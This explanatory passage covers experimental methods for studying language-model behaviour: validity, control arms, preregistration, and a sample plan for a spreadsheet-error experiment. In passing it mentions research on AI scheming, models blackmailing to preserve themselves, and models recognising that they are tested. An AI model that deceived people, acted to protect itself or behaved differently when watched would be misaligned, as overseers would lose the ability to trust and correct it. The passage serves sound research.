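Järviniemi and colleagues believe that these precautions protect their main findings but admit that it is hard to assess how well they worked. They distinguish *construct validity*, which is whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure, from *ecological validity*, which is whether its results hold in ordinary use. The precautions address only the first. The team had still adjusted the final environments to produce misbehaviour, and some models visibly recognised that they were being tested.

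A third precaution is to develop the method on one set of scenarios and run the experiment on another. The details of the second set cannot have been chosen to work with the factor under study. These scenarios may produce the behaviour less often, in which case the experiment will need more sessions.

### What a single run can show

Some claims can be tested without measuring how often a behaviour occurs. If a developer maintains that its model never blackmails anyone, one genuine case refutes this, however long it took to find. Järviniemi and colleagues accept searching for failures to show that a model's safeguards can fail, but they object to using the same search to explain why the model misbehaved.

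One session that shows the behaviour is also far more informative than one that doesn't. If the behaviour never appears in n independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 sessions without it are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. Someone still has to read the transcript of a single positive case. If the model that classifies the sessions flags 1% of them by mistake, we should expect about one flag in 100 sessions even if the behaviour never occurs.

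In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make an existence argument about ability instead of misbehaviour. They aim to refute the claim that language models only reuse superficial patterns from their training text. Some clear exceptions are enough to refute that claim, so they set aside how consistently models succeed in different contexts.

They still needed control arms. In one task, a model had to write a story in an invented language built from letter pairs that are rare in English. Unusual letters in the story might just have been copied from the prompt, so the team compared three prompts, collecting 50 independent outputs per prompt from each of five models. GPT-4o's results show why the middle condition matters.

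| Prompt | Rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs (median) |
|---|---|
| Write an ordinary story | 0% |
| Write an ordinary story, with the rare pairs listed in the prompt | 0.2% |
| Write a story in a language built from the listed pairs | 57% |

Echoing had a detectable effect, but it was far too small to account for the stories in the invented language. For Llama, the only base model in the study, the second and third conditions did not reliably differ. That would be a problem for a claim about all language models, but not for a claim that some can do it.

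An output that occurs once shows that the output is possible. Attributing it to an ability, a goal or a threat requires a comparison with sessions that lack the supposed cause. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Summerfield and colleagues made a similar demand in 2025, when they criticised research on AI scheming as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. This criticism has less force against a demonstration that a safeguard can fail than against a claim that a model misbehaved to preserve itself.

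### Preregistration

A clear hypothesis is only useful if the researcher chose it before seeing the results. In *preregistration*, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration for the same reason that psychology did. When a large project published in 2015 repeated psychological studies, only 36% of the repetitions produced significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies.

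Researchers who study language models have even more choices, including the model, the wording, the settings, the retry rules and how they extract an answer from the text. Vaccaro showed how such choices affect results on *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She varied the model family, system prompt, distance of the anchor, way of presenting it, question and treatment of outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement in the opposite direction. A researcher could select three models that agreed and present them as a robustness test.

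The simulation shows how much selection is possible, not how often researchers do it. Selection need not be deliberate. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers have to state the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for retries and refusals. They also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work, and to separate planned tests from exploration. A plan can include decisions that depend on results if the rules are fixed in advance, such as using harder questions if a pilot model answers more than 90% correctly.

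Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost is the problem, because researchers can easily run a long search and leave no trace of it. Others argue that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can then rerun the experiment. Rerunning would catch a result that was significant only by chance, but not one that depends on a carefully selected prompt, because the rerun would use the same prompt.

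As Vaccaro acknowledges, a dishonest researcher can explore first and register the successful version afterwards, although a public record makes this riskier. Because experiments on models are cheap, a researcher can also explore freely, then register the final plan and collect new sessions on scenarios that were not used to choose it. This check is often too expensive with human participants.

### A run sheet for the spreadsheet experiment

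A researcher could register the following plan to measure the effect of the deadline and the remark about checking on how often the assistant points out the error.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Arms | Five: neither remark, deadline only, remark about checking only, both, and the bare request. In the first four, a placebo sentence replaces each absent remark. |
| Wordings | Three for each remark and two for each placebo. The program draws them at random for each block and uses the same ones throughout that block. |
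| Scenarios | 100 spreadsheets drawn from the kinds of files that users submit, each with one inserted error. Another 20 are for pilot work only. |
| Sessions | Five per arm for each spreadsheet, 2,500 in all. |
| Isolation | Programming interface, dated model version, no stored conversation, and a new copy of the spreadsheet for every session. |
| Order | 500 blocks. Each contains one session from every arm with the same spreadsheet. The program shuffles the blocks and the order within them, and sends each block together. |
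| Outcome | Whether the reply points out the inserted error. A separate model classifies the reply without seeing the request, and a person checks 100 replies drawn at random. |
| Exclusions | Restart a session only after a network or server fault, from the original prompt, up to three times. If it still fails, drop its block and report this. Refusals and replies without a summary stay in the data. |
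| Main analysis | For each spreadsheet, subtract the catch rate with neither remark from the rate with the deadline only. Average the 100 differences. |
| Second analysis | For each spreadsheet, calculate the interaction between the two remarks, and average the 100 results. |
| Checks | Compare the bare request with the placebos, and the first 250 blocks with the last 250. Label any other comparison as exploratory. |
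| Stopping | Finish all the blocks before looking at the results. If the provider withdraws the model, analyse the completed blocks. |

The main analysis gives one difference per spreadsheet, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by √100. This accounts for both chance variation between sessions and real variation between spreadsheets. Treating all the sessions as unrelated would miss the variation between spreadsheets.

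For planning, suppose the catch rate is 78% with the placebos and 69% with a deadline, and the deadline's effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between spreadsheets. The standard error is then about 3.2 points, and the experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point effect at the 5% level. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 20 points between spreadsheets, its standard error is about 4.4 points, so the experiment would almost certainly detect a 30-point interaction but would often miss a 10-point one. The pilot can show whether these assumptions are reasonable. If the effect varies more than expected, the researcher should add spreadsheets before registering the plan, because extra sessions on the same 100 would not reduce the error that comes from variation between spreadsheets.
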